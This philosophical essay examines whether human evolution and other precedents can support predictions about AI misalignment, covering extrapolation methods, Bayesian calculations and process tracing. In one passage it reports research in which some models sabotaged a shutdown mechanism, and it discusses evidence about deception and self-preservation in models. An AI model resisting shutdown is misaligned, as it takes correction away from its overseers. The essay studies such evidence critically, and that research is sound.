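The more specific the predicted outcome is, the more an argument from analogy depends on the two cases sharing a cause. Bridges can fail because of wind, bad foundations or an overloaded deck, so the absence of one of these causes is weak evidence that a bridge is safe. The twisting that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge has far fewer possible causes. Similarly, many mechanisms could give an AI system some goal that its developers did not intend, but a system without the mechanism that produced human desires would be much less likely to have the particular mixture of desires that people have.

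### Eyes that evolved separately

In convergent evolution, separate lineages independently evolve similar features. The usual example is the camera eye, which both octopuses and vertebrates have. Putnam noted that the two eyes have almost identical structures although they evolved from different kinds of cells. He admitted that evolution might likewise always arrive at a single physical basis for pain, but he considered this an ambitious hypothesis.

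The eyes are less alike than Putnam suggested. The philosopher Mark Couch points out that they have different retinas and light-sensitive pigments, and focus light differently. They also respond to different stimuli and at different speeds. Insects have compound eyes, made of many small units, and experts have found those hard to classify too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shapiro and Polger's 2012 criteria ruled out camera and compound eyes as a case of multiple realization, but Godman reports that their 2016 book accepts them as one.

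One conclusion people can draw from the repeated evolution of eyes is that lineages tend to evolve them where there is light and seeing helps animals survive, whatever cells they start with. That would be a reason to expect eyes in animals on another sunlit planet. The variety of pigments and retinas gives this conclusion some support, because it suggests that the lineages evolved eyes independently.

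The other conclusion is that all eyes face the same constraint. An eye has to carry light to a sensitive surface without losing the information in it, as Block notes, so the part that faces the world must be transparent. Octopus and human eyes would resemble each other in this respect even if eyes had evolved only twice. The constraint also applies to cameras. People can use it to predict what an eye will be like if there is one, but it is no reason to expect one to exist.

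The resemblance between eyes is mainly evidence of a constraint. Showing a tendency to evolve eyes requires knowing how often eyes appear and how many lineages could have evolved them but did not. Polger and Shapiro reject the idea that convergent evolution makes multiple realization likely. According to Levin, they argue partly that the laws governing a complex trait leave little room for its physical basis to vary. Where that is true, a target that lacks the usual mechanism is less likely to show the outcome.

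The cases must also be independent, and it isn't always obvious whether they are. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of molecules to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. The philosopher John Bickle argues that they inherited it from a common ancestor, and that evolution has hardly altered these molecules since because they do such basic work in cells. If he is right, the three species provide one piece of evidence about how memory has to work, not three.

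### Mowshowitz's counterfactual

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has made the most direct reply to Pope. He asks what people would have concluded if human abilities had grown slowly and steadily over millions of years, and if people had for the most part consciously tried to spread their genes. He thinks it would have been crazy to leave our expectations about AI entirely unchanged in that case. But if that history would have been reassuring, the actual history must be at least somewhat worrying.

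This follows from the rules of probability. If an observation would lower the probability of a hypothesis, failing to make that observation must raise it, though perhaps only slightly. Someone who says that evolution is no evidence either way must also say that evolution would have been no evidence if it had produced deliberate fitness maximizers.

Mowshowitz also makes a weaker objection, that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from historical precedent because the exact mechanism behind a past event seldom recurs. Pérez-González and Iranzo would reply that many of those arguments should be ruled out.

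### The dispute in numbers

The following figures are invented and cover only the part of the argument about fitness. The hypothesis is that anything shaped by selection or training tends to end up pursuing something other than what the process rewarded. Suppose somebody gives this a probability of 0.5 before learning anything about humans. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that humans do not deliberately maximize their fitness is 0.9. If it is false, the probability is 0.6, since humans might have turned out that way for some other reason.

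They then observe that humans do not maximize fitness. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the general tendency becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

If humans had turned out to be fitness maximizers, the likelihoods would have been 0.1 and 0.4, and the probability would have fallen to 0.2. Mowshowitz is right given these figures, although the actual observation changes the probability much less than the hypothetical one would have.

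Now suppose they also discover a cause specific to human evolution that guaranteed the outcome whether or not there is a general tendency. Both likelihoods become 1, and the probability returns to 0.5. The observation is no longer evidence either way, because humans would have turned out the same with or without the tendency. The landmines in Pope's example are a cause of this kind.

In practice, nobody will be certain that such a cause was sufficient. The table shows the results at different levels of confidence, assuming the original likelihoods apply whenever the cause was not sufficient.

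| Probability that the cause guaranteed the outcome | Likelihood with a general tendency | Likelihood without one | Resulting probability of the tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Mowshowitz says that evolution would still be evidence even if all of Pope's individual arguments were correct. The last row shows that this is wrong if those arguments establish a sufficient cause unrelated to any general tendency. But Pope's conclusion that there is no reason to mention evolution at all also requires the certainty assumed in that row. With any less certainty, some evidence remains, though at 0.9 there is so little that Pope would be right for most practical purposes.

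The table is also based on the assumption that the special cause was equally likely to exist with or without the general tendency. Mowshowitz's answer to the landmine example casts doubt on this. If a major carmaker had used landmines as hubcaps while dominating the market, the discovery would show how badly companies can misjudge obvious dangers, even if it taught engineers little about cars. Similarly, the feature of human evolution that led people away from fitness might be the kind of feature that selection and training often produce. If it was twice as likely to arise when the general tendency exists, finding it would raise the probability of the tendency from 0.5 to about 0.67, even though the feature guaranteed the outcome.

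Pope and Mowshowitz therefore disagree mostly about whether a cause peculiar to human evolution was sufficient for the outcome, and about how well anyone knows this. The engineers could settle the question for EVO-Inc. by putting ordinary hubcaps on one of its cars and landmines on somebody else's. Nobody can run a similar experiment to decide which row of the table fits human evolution, because it happened only once.

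## The case for studying AI directly

Researchers can train an AI system, change something and train it again, which is one reason to consider studying AI directly instead of relying on a precedent. The test already requires checking each causal driver in AI. Someone who has checked them all may know enough to make the prediction without mentioning evolution or corporations.

### The extrapolator's circle

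The objection began as a criticism of animal experiments. In a 1993 article, the philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks distinguished hypothetical analog models, which give researchers ideas to test in humans, from causal analog models, which are supposed to show what causes what in humans. In *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, they accept animals as hypothetical models but think they are probably unsuitable as causal ones. Evolution should lead us to expect causal differences between species, and *Causal Disanalogy II* points to examples in toxicology, virology and stroke research.

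A researcher could answer that some animals are similar enough in the ways that matter, but trying to show this leads to a problem called the extrapolator's circle. Steel starts from the premise that extrapolation is worthwhile only when studying the target directly has important limits. In a passage Trott quotes, Steel asks how anyone could know that two systems are alike in the relevant ways "without already knowing the causal relationship in the target".

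The philosopher Donal Khosrowi gives a compact version. According to Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, suppose an experiment shows that X causes Y in population A by way of Z:

X → Z → Y

To find out whether X also causes Y in population B, it seems important to check that the same mechanism exists there, which means learning that X causes Z in B and that Z causes Y in B. But those two facts together already imply that X causes Y in B, which makes the experiment on A redundant.

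Someone who argues from evolution has the same difficulty. If they show that every cause of the human outcome also operates in AI training, and that nothing there cancels the effect, they have shown that training will produce the outcome. Their argument then no longer depends on the human example.

### The extrapolator's bind

Evidence from the source can lose its value long before anyone knows the whole mechanism in the target. *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi, 2021) therefore replaces the circle with a broader problem, the extrapolator's bind. A method of extrapolation may require knowledge of the target that nobody can get, such as how a social policy works at the level of brain cells. Or people may get the required knowledge and find that it answers the question without any evidence from the source.

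Microfinance provides small loans and similar services to poor households. Suppose a trial in one region finds that access to loans makes households better off because they invest in durable goods. Older borrowers invest more than younger ones, so the effect depends on age. To predict the effect in a region where people are younger, analysts can adjust the result for age, but only if loans lead to investment there too, investment raises welfare by a similar amount, and no other effect of the loans counteracts the benefit.

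Each assumption needs evidence from the new region. The analysts might study whether households there want durable goods enough to invest in them or would use the money in some less helpful way. As this evidence accumulates, the analysts can more easily work out the effect from local information alone. Eventually they could make the same prediction without the original trial.

Khosrowi treats this as a matter of degree and suggests measuring it by replacing the evidence from the source with its opposite and seeing whether the conclusion changes. If the opposite finding, that loans made households poorer, would not lead the analysts to expect harm in the new region, then the trial has little influence on what they predict. It may still affect how confident they are, as when a good experiment elsewhere supports weak local evidence for the same conclusion.

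Mowshowitz's counterfactual applies the same test to evolution. In the earlier invented figures, the probability of a general tendency for selection and training to lead away from what they reward was 0.6 given the actual human outcome and 0.2 given the opposite one. Those figures left out all evidence from AI. Suppose researchers also have experimental results from AI that are fifty times as likely if the tendency exists as if it does not, and that are independent of the human case. The probability becomes 0.99 with the actual human outcome and 0.93 with the opposite one. With no information about humans, it is 0.98. Evolution is still evidence, but the human outcome now changes the probability by only 0.06, compared with 0.4 before.

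The more precise a prediction about AI is, the more knowledge of the AI system it requires. Predicting which unintended goals a system will have, and how strongly it will pursue them, would take so much knowledge of its training that an analogy with evolution would add little. For the vaguer prediction that training can produce some unintended goal, a few experiments may be enough to establish it without the analogy.

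On Khosrowi's account, an extrapolation succeeds only if it answers the question people asked, has enough support, is accurate, and still depends to some extent on the evidence from the source. A prediction that meets every condition except the last is a good prediction but not an extrapolation.

### Starting from the claim about the target

In *Against external validity* (2018), the philosopher Julian Reiss proposes that researchers begin with the claim about the target, such as "vinyl chloride causes liver cancer in humans", and ask what evidence that claim needs. Researchers often work in the opposite order, establishing a result in an experiment and then asking how far it generalizes.

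The only good reason to take a detour through another system, Reiss argues, is that the detour is more reliable. Let p be the probability that the best direct study would give to the claim about the target. Let q be the probability that a study of the source would give to the matching claim about the source, and r the reliability of the step from source to target. The detour is worth taking only if

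r × q > p.

If r is 0.85 and a direct study would give 0.7, the study of the source has to give more than about 0.82. This is a demanding standard, because extrapolating to AI adds uncertainty to that of the original result. The formula compares the two approaches as alternatives, but people can often use both. A weak direct study and a fairly good precedent may together be more convincing than either alone.

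Reiss divides the evidence for a claim into two kinds. The first is what people would expect to see if the claim were true, such as a correlation between exposure to a chemical and a disease. The second is evidence against other explanations of what they saw. For example, a 1955 study showed that faulty diagnosis was extremely unlikely to explain the pattern of recorded deaths from lung cancer, because the errors would have to be about ten times as great among men as among women. The case for a claim grows stronger as researchers rule out more of the serious alternatives.

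Precedents have a more modest role in this approach. Laboratory experiments on mice and rats linked vinyl chloride to angiosarcoma of the liver, and doctors later found the same cancer in people exposed to the chemical. Because this cancer is very rare, hardly anything except vinyl chloride could explain the correlation. The animal experiments had shown researchers what to look for, and the human data then justified the conclusion. AI researchers could use an argument from evolution in the same way if they could derive from it a failure specific enough to look for.

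Animal results can also support a claim about humans through a general rule. Every known human carcinogen that scientists have adequately tested on animals causes cancer in at least one species. So if a chemical causes cancer in humans, we should expect a positive animal test, whether or not the animal shares the human mechanism. This rule is based on many chemicals that scientists have studied in both humans and animals, but arguments about AI from evolution or corporations have no comparable record.

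### Has direct evidence already replaced evolution?

Some critics of the argument from evolution think it is outdated. They compare it to estimating the casualties of the next war from the average of past wars, which is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else but almost worthless for someone who knows which countries are fighting and with what weapons. In 2005, a broad analogy with evolution may have been worth including in a best guess about AI. By 2026, researchers had a great deal of evidence about how trained systems behave in situations unlike their training. The critics accept that some of this evidence is poor, but it has the advantage of coming from AI systems themselves.

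They also give an example of an analogy that misled people. Chatbots learned to converse about as well as most people while showing little sign of having goals. In 2015, it was natural to expect that any machine able to converse intelligently would have goals that were easy to observe, because intelligence and the pursuit of goals seem to go together in animals. Looking at one of these chatbots would have corrected that mistake.

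The critics still agree evolution shows that selecting for a criterion can produce a creature with goals other than meeting it. But they deny that evolution shows how likely this is in AI.

A defender can reply that evolution was only one piece of evidence for a more general argument. When a process adjusts a complicated system until it scores well, the score does not reveal how the system achieves it, so nobody can safely infer how the system will behave in new conditions without studying it further. This argument is reasonable, but a defender who makes it concedes most of the critics' point. If the remedy is to study the system, then evolution was a reason to begin the research and is much less useful for predicting the results.

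The critics have a strong argument when the question is about a system that researchers can test. If people want to know whether a particular model misleads its users, they should test that model. The argument is weaker for systems that nobody has built.

### Systems that do not exist yet

The standard reply to the extrapolator's circle is that a partial comparison can be enough, as it was for aflatoxin. Someone could likewise compare a few stages of AI training with the precedent and rely on the precedent for the rest.

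Khosrowi objects that the aflatoxin case was unusually favourable. People had already eaten contaminated food, and some had developed liver cancer. Many of them also had hepatitis B, a common cause of the same cancer, so scientists needed to know whether aflatoxin was also a cause. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation, because it assigns a cause to something that has already happened. Predictive extrapolation, which concerns the future effect of something the target has never experienced, is harder.

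For example, suppose that free bed nets treated with insecticide have reduced malaria in one country, and officials want to know whether they would do so in another. The nets work only if people hang them properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing. If nobody in the second country has ever received a net, its health records contain no information about how people there would use the nets or how well they would work. The officials could hand some out and observe the results, but then they would be running the experiment that the extrapolation was supposed to replace.

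They can still study parts of the mechanism, for example by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes or asking residents what they would do with a free net. The residents' answers may be unreliable, since people misjudge their own future behaviour and sometimes have reasons to mislead. A few such checks could expose an important difference between the countries, but they would not by themselves reveal the size of the effect. Estimating that would still rely partly on evidence from the first country.

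Forecasts about advanced AI are predictive in this sense. There are no records of how a system behaves before somebody builds it, and building one to test a prediction that it will be dangerous may be a bad idea. Researchers instead study today's models, using them as the source and the future system as the target. This leads back to the circle, because it would help to know how future models will work when judging whether present ones are a good guide.

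So "studying AI directly" often means extrapolating from a closer source. The future system can't be studied directly, so in Reiss's terms there is no p, and people have to compare one indirect method with another. Present models have a large advantage in q because researchers can repeat experiments on them and change one thing at a time. They probably have an advantage in r as well, as long as developers keep building systems in much the same way. The size of the advantage in r depends on what changes before the future system is built.

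### What a result about today's models has to show

Before carrying a result forward, people need to know what the result is. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examine research that describes failures of AI in human terms such as deception or self-preservation. They distinguish three kinds of evidence by what each allows researchers to claim:

- Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate, in a stated setting and by a stated method of scoring.
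- Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has some effect that matters for safety, across reasonable changes in wording, users and settings. If the effect is on people, the researchers usually need to study people.
- Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens. It requires researchers to intervene on the suspected cause and to test other explanations.

In one experiment, some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. A later investigation traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task, although the behaviour alone could easily suggest a desire for self-preservation. Forecasts depend heavily on the cause. If it was ambiguity, clearer instructions might solve the problem in a later model, whereas a desire to survive could get worse as models become more capable.

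Even the measured rate of misalignment can depend on how answers are scored. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers from AI models in several reasonable ways, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

Gupta and colleagues' example of good causal evidence is a study of why chatbots refuse harmful requests. The researchers who ran it found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to control refusal. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing, while their general abilities stayed about the same. Gupta and colleagues think this kind of evidence is appropriate when a safety argument has to hold when conditions change, and moving to a future model is a large change.

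Some people object that demanding better evidence is dangerous when the possible harm is catastrophic. Companies used calls for more evidence to delay rules on tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. Gupta and colleagues answer that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring, outside evaluation and further research. They object only to describing uncertain evidence as settled. This seems right, and it applies equally to evolution, since a precedent can be a good reason for caution even if it is a poor basis for a forecast.

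In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), Schulz and Scheuber set out requirements for applying results from AI to humans. They discuss an experiment in which GPT-4 answered a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose after it read about a traumatic event and fell after it read a relaxation text. Some psychiatrists and AI researchers hope to test treatments on models in this way before giving them to patients.

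Schulz and Scheuber set three conditions. Researchers must show that the experience caused the change, by comparing the model with an identical copy that did not have the experience. They must rule out explanations that involve no process shared with humans. And the results must fit one theory of the human condition better than its rivals.

Other explanations are hard to rule out for a language model, because its training text describes how frightened people answer questionnaires, and the model may be imitating them. To test this, Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would score after reading each text. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes, so the experiment cannot distinguish an anxious state from a good imitation. When training rather than a text produces the change, Schulz and Scheuber recommend describing the training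 to a copy of the model without that training. If the copy behaves the same way, the description alone may explain the result.

Research on learned helplessness shows why the rival theories matter. After dogs received shocks they could not stop, they failed to escape later shocks that they could have stopped. One theory was that the dogs had learned that nothing they did would help. Another was that passivity is the normal response to long-lasting shocks, and that having control suppresses it. Both theories predicted the same behaviour for decades. Then researchers switched off part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while they were stopping shocks. Those rats later became as passive as rats that had never had control, which only the second theory predicted.

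Schulz and Scheuber applied their conditions to 43 published studies. Eleven fully met the condition about causes. No study of a model trained on text had tested and ruled out the possibility that the model was continuing its training text. Three compared rival theories, but none was conclusive.

These conditions were designed for inferences about patients, but they would also improve inferences about later AI systems. A model may behave like a scheming machine because its training data included stories about scheming machines. If so, whether a later model does the same could depend on its own training data and how its developers train it to use that data.

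### From one model to the next

Researchers may have good evidence about a present model and about each later stage of its use, but still be unable to combine it. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that two well-supported inferences do not automatically make a well-supported chain. The end of one has to match the beginning of the next in system, cases, conditions, outcome and period. If any of these differs, researchers need evidence that the difference does not matter.

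A match in all five is still not enough. Suppose one study finds that AI systems with higher test scores make fewer errors in drafts of legal memos, and another finds that lawyers catch 90 percent of the errors in those drafts. It is tempting to multiply. Let B be the test score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the memo after review. The correct calculation is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B),

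where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. The review study supplies only P(Z | D), which averages over systems with different scores. The shortcut generally works only if, once people know the state of the draft, the score tells them nothing more about how the review will go.

Reynolds describes how this could fail. Weaker systems might invent citations, which lawyers notice, while stronger systems might leave out important cases, which lawyers miss. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 100 memos from each system, with at most one error per memo.

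| System | Errors in drafts | Errors lawyers catch | Errors expected to remain at a 90% catch rate | Errors that do remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-scoring | 40 | 38 | 4 | 2 |
| Higher-scoring | 10 | 7 | 1 | 3 |

The lawyers do catch 45 of the 50 errors, or 90 percent. Yet the system with the higher score produces worse memos after review. People make the same kind of assumption when they expect human reviewers to catch a future model's mistakes as well as they catch a current model's.

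Reynolds also discusses a law firm that skips the general test and measures errors in its own reviewed memos. For the firm's purposes, this local study replaces the test score and is often the better basis for a decision, though it doesn't confirm that the score predicts anything. Critics of the evolution analogy make the same argument for studying AI directly. But the study covers only the system the firm tested. If the developer releases a new version, the study doesn't show how well that version performs, even if the product keeps its name.

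Relationships that hold across one generation of models can change in the next. Reynolds cites the researcher David Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four AI benchmarks. In 2023 and 2024, a single underlying dimension accounted for 92 percent of the variation in models' scores. After the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, the figure dropped to 64 percent. Four benchmarks are too few to establish the new pattern, but it would have been a mistake to treat the old one as a permanent fact about AI.

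Researchers can at least test such forecasts by writing down what they expect of the next model based on the current one, then comparing their predictions with the new model once it exists. If the forecasts keep succeeding, this is evidence that present models are a usable guide to their near successors. It is weaker evidence about systems built by a new method or able to do things no earlier model could.

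## Whether one historical case can reveal its causes

People need to know what caused an outcome in the precedent before they can look for the same causes in AI. When nobody can rerun the precedent, as with human evolution or the history of a particular corporation, they have to infer the causes from the evidence that remains.

Social scientists use process tracing to test a causal explanation of a single case against the traces that each step should have left. This method examines only the source, unlike Steel's comparative process tracing, which compares the source with the target.

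### From a hypothesis to its traces

In *Process Tracing*, the political scientists Bennett and Checkel (2012) describe fifty dominoes lying on a table. Somebody may have pushed the first one and each knocked over the next, or the wind or a bump to the table may have brought them all down. Nobody saw it happen, but the explanations predict different evidence. If the dominoes knocked each other over, a person in the next room might have heard a rapid series of clicks, and the dominoes should mostly point the same way.

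Process tracing begins with a hypothesized chain of events, stated in enough detail that someone could find a mistake in it. The researcher works out what traces each link should have left, does the same for rival explanations, and compares the predictions with the evidence. Bennett and Checkel recommend setting out every explanation's predictions in advance, and warn against testing a favourite explanation first and turning to its rivals only for the evidence it doesn't explain.

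Evidence sometimes suggests a new hypothesis partway through a case study. Researchers can still test it on the same case if they use evidence independent of what suggested it.

### The four standard tests

A clue supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera used this idea to distinguish four tests:

- In a straw-in-the-wind test, the clue is only somewhat more probable under the hypothesis than under its rivals, so the result changes little either way.
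- In a hoop test, the clue is almost certain if the hypothesis is true but also fairly probable if it is false. For example, a murder suspect must have been in the state on the day of the murder. Failing this test is very damaging, but many innocent people would pass it.
- In a smoking-gun test, the clue is very improbable unless the hypothesis is true, though it may be missing even then. Someone holding a smoking gun beside the body is probably guilty, but most murderers are not caught like that.
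- In a doubly decisive test, the clue is almost certain if the hypothesis is true and very improbable if it is false. A bank camera that films the face of every robber provides such a test.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of each result. Suppose a researcher gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.4 and then finds a smoking gun, a clue with a probability of 0.3 if the hypothesis is true and 0.02 if it is false. The new probability is

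(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.02) = 0.12 / 0.132 ≈ 0.91.

Now suppose the same hypothesis faces a hoop test instead. It would pass with probability 0.95 if true, and the clue would turn up with probability 0.6 if one of its rivals were true. The chances of failing are therefore 0.05 and 0.4, and a failure changes the probability to

(0.4 × 0.05) / (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.02 / 0.26 ≈ 0.08.

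The table gives both possible results for each test, always starting from 0.4. All the likelihoods are invented.

| Test | Chance of the clue if the hypothesis is true | Chance of the clue if it is false | Probability after finding the clue | Probability after not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
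| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

### The tests in "Silver Blaze"

In *Understanding Process Tracing*, the political scientist David Collier (2011) illustrates the tests with a Sherlock Holmes story. The racehorse Silver Blaze disappears from its stable one night, and its trainer, John Straker, turns up dead with his head shattered. Suspicion falls on Fitzroy Simpson, who had been hanging around the stable looking for inside information about a race. Holmes works out that Straker had led the horse away to injure it secretly, and that it killed him with a kick.

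The most famous clue is that the dog did nothing in the night, which suggests that it knew whoever took the horse. Collier counts this as only a straw in the wind, because it fits Straker without showing that he was the visitor. Another straw in the wind is a bill for expensive women's clothes in Straker's pocket. His wife knew nothing about the clothes, so he may have needed money to buy presents for another woman.

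The curried mutton is stronger evidence. Somebody had drugged the stable boy with opium, and the curry hid the taste. Only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for curry that evening, so the clue is a smoking gun for the hypothesis that the plot began in that household.

The hypothesis that Simpson killed Straker passes one hoop test, because Simpson was carrying a possible murder weapon. The hypothesis that Straker killed himself fails another, because he could not have struck the blow himself. Collier also treats the curry as a hoop test that eliminates Simpson, who had no influence over the household's dinner. But this assumes that whoever drugged the boy also killed Straker. In Holmes's solution, Straker drugged the boy and was then killed by the horse, so the curry rules out Simpson for the drugging but only makes him less likely to be the killer.

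The strength of a test often depends on assumptions. Simpson was timid, for example. If timid men never commit savage murders, his timidity proves him innocent, but if they occasionally do, it is only weak evidence of his innocence, known as a "straw in the wind".

A single clue is rarely doubly decisive, meaning that it confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Collier builds a doubly decisive test by combining the hoop tests that rule out the two human suspects with several weaker clues that point to the horse.

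### What the probabilities add

In *Process Tracing with Bayes*, Andrew Bennett (2014) withdraws his earlier claim that passing a hoop test is necessary for a hypothesis and passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient. No test should move a hypothesis's probability all the way to 0 or 1, because evidence can be wrong or missing and a better explanation may turn up.

Several weak clues can together provide strong evidence. Five independent straw-in-the-wind clues, each as strong as the one in the table, would raise the probability from 0.4 to about 0.84. If all five came from one witness who might be lying, they would raise it much less.

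The arithmetic can also expose overconfidence. Someone whose confidence in a hypothesis rises from 40 to 95 percent must think the evidence is more than 28 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Anyone who thinks that ratio is too high should be less than 95 percent confident.

Researchers disagree about whether to write such numbers down, since most of them are guesses. In 2014, Bennett knew of no full study that had done so, and some methodologists thought it would give a false impression of precision. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a reply to more recent doubts, argues that Bayesian reasoning can strengthen this kind of research. Even rough numbers help by making researchers ask how probable a clue would be if their favourite explanation were false.

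### Showing that one step caused the next

Suppose somebody thinks a campaign in Ghana led to free health care by making the public demand it, and that this demand persuaded the government. Surveys could show that the public demanded free care, and speeches could show that ministers came to support it, but the ministers might have changed their minds for some other reason.

Evidence that each step in a case happened does not show that one step caused the next. Saying that A caused B usually means that B would not have happened without A, and evidence from the actual case does not obviously show what would have happened without A. The philosopher Yafeng Wang argues in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (2026) that this difficulty is general, and credits the philosophers Rosa Runhardt and Christopher Clarke with raising versions of it.

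Runhardt's example is a study of the Second Chechen War. The study found good evidence that foreign insurgents arrived, that schools and training camps followed, and that fighters then adopted tactics such as suicide bombing. It did not look for evidence of what would have happened without the insurgents or the camps. Runhardt recommends comparing the war with similar conflicts that had no foreign insurgents, but Wang replies that conflicts that are similar enough are hard to find.

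Wang offers a partial solution. Different causes can produce the same general kind of outcome, but the details usually differ. If the recession that began in 2008 helped populist parties in Europe, those parties should have gained most soon afterwards, in the regions it hit hardest and among the people who lost most. There is less reason to expect that pattern if something else caused their success. This applies the earlier comparison of likelihoods to the details of the outcome.

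Inferring the causes of a single case requires background knowledge about what each cause usually does and a detailed description of the outcome. Many explanations fit the bare fact that humans do not maximize their genetic fitness, but fewer are likely to fit the particular things people want instead.

### Why Congress passed tougher crime laws

Wang applies this idea to political scientist Vesla Weaver's study of the punitive crime laws that the United States passed between about 1965 and 1972. Weaver argues that conservative politicians who had lost the fight over civil rights took up crime as a new issue in order to regain control over racial policy. One rival explanation is that politicians were responding to rising crime, and another is that they were responding to public resentment of the civil rights movement.

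The first evidence is the content of the laws. Lawmakers introduced nearly 100 federal measures against rioting between 1965 and 1969, although property crime was growing fastest and riots accounted for little of the increase in crime. This focus on riots is surprising if lawmakers only wanted to reduce crime, but less so if they were responding to angry voters, many of whom resented the riots.

A technical change to the Safe Streets Act of 1968 is better evidence against the explanation based on public anger. The original plan sent federal money straight to cities, where liberal Democrats and Black officials often controlled the agencies that would receive it. House Republicans redirected the money to the states, which gave conservative governors more say over how to spend it. Few voters would have known or cared about the difference, so public anger is unlikely to have caused the change.

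The timing counts against both rival explanations. Crime had been rising for nearly a decade before it became a major political issue, and polls show little public concern about it until 1966. By then, conservatives had already made it a campaign theme and proposed the first laws.

Weaver's last piece of evidence is that the politicians behind the laws had earlier defended segregation, often with the same arguments about crime. This fits a deliberate strategy better than a simple response to crime. It is weaker evidence against the resentment explanation, because politicians who depended on resentful white voters would probably have defended segregation too.

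Together these details are good evidence that the strategy helped cause the push for tougher laws. That conclusion still depends on interpretation, as Wang acknowledges, because deciding that a provision was designed for racial control means judging what its supporters intended.

### Asking the people involved

Researchers can also learn whether one event led to another by asking people why they acted. In *Process Tracing and Narrative Science*, the philosopher Sharon Crasnow stresses that researchers need evidence of the connections between the parts of a mechanism as well as of the parts themselves. Her examples include Elisabeth Wood's study of the civil war in El Salvador, where about a third of the rural poor supported the insurgency, although the danger was great and they had little to gain personally.

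Wood conducted more than 200 interviews. Participants in the insurgency described a moral commitment, outrage at the government's violence, and pride in making history, whereas people who had stayed out did not. Participation rose when government repression made it more dangerous, which is hard to explain by personal gain. The interviews help connect the repression to the decision to resist, though people may remember their motives as nobler than they were.

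Human motives also complicate the question of what would have happened without a given cause. Wang reports an objection by the philosopher Matthew Rellihan that when people can't reach a goal one way, they tend to look for another. For example, a factory manager who dumps waste in a river at night might have been willing to bribe an inspector if the river had been guarded. The pollution might then have occurred without the night dumping, but the night dumping still caused it. So a researcher who asks only whether the outcome would have happened without some factor can miss real causes.

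### What one case leaves uncertain

Critics say that process tracing could go on forever, because there is always another step between any two steps in a causal chain. Bennett and Checkel accept that there is no infallible rule for how much detail to include or how far back to go. When the political scientist Robert Putnam traced differences between northern and southern Italy to the eleventh century, critics objected that he had skipped long periods and neglected more recent causes. Bennett and Checkel suggest moving on from one kind of evidence once it becomes repetitive, because a different kind is then more useful. To draw an analogy, researchers need only enough detail to know what to look for in the target.

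The records are often selective. People destroy or classify documents, and a new government that controls the archives may release only what embarrasses its opponents. Interviews, newspaper articles and official papers may look like separate sources when they all repeat one person's story. Missing evidence is informative only if somebody would probably have found it had it existed. American forces searched Iraq for months after the 2003 invasion and questioned officials who would have known about any weapons of mass destruction. Since large weapons programmes leave documents and equipment behind, finding nothing was strong evidence that the weapons did not exist.

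Researchers can also fail to think of the right explanation. A detective who considered only human suspects in "Silver Blaze" could have eliminated all but one and accused an innocent person. The smoking-gun calculation has the same weakness, because the figure of 0.02 should cover every way the hypothesis could be false. Suppose an explanation that nobody has listed has a probability of 0.1 and predicts the clue as well as the hypothesis does. The clue then raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.4 to only 0.75, instead of 0.91.

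Two explanations of the same event can also both be true. Bennett points out that a sneeze may come from a cold, an allergy, bright light or all three together, so evidence of bright light does not rule out the cold. Likewise, good evidence for one cause of a historical event does not show that it was the only cause.

Even when researchers fully explain one case, the same outcome may have different causes elsewhere. They seldom know beforehand how widely an explanation will apply. According to Bennett and Checkel, Darwin studied a few species and arrived at a theory about all species, whereas Checkel and others studied how European institutions shape the people who work in them and arrived at explanations that applied only to contemporary Europe.

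### Prehistory and company archives

These limits affect the two arguments about AI differently. For human evolution, the worst problems are missing steps and explanations that nobody has considered. Early humans left no written records, and their bones and tools reveal little about what they wanted. Most of the steps in deep prehistory have left no trace, which is a different problem from the endless supply of intermediate steps that critics of process tracing worry about.

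When few traces of past events survive, it is hard to rule out a hypothesis by failing to find evidence for it. Suppose a hypothesis with a probability of 0.4 implies an event that would have left a distinctive trace, but only one such trace in a hundred survives. Failing to find the trace lowers the probability only to about 0.398. Many rival explanations can therefore remain plausible for a long time, including some that nobody has thought of yet. Features of the outcome that are still observable, such as human desires today, may be better evidence than the record of the intermediate steps.

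Researchers who study firms with archives have the opposite problem. Memos, minutes and emails can show who knew what and when, sometimes to the day, so researchers have plenty of steps to trace and must decide where to stop. The main danger is that the records, like fossils, are a biased sample. Unlike gaps in the fossil record, gaps in an archive may be deliberate, because the people who wrote and kept the records may have wanted to protect themselves, for example from lawsuits.

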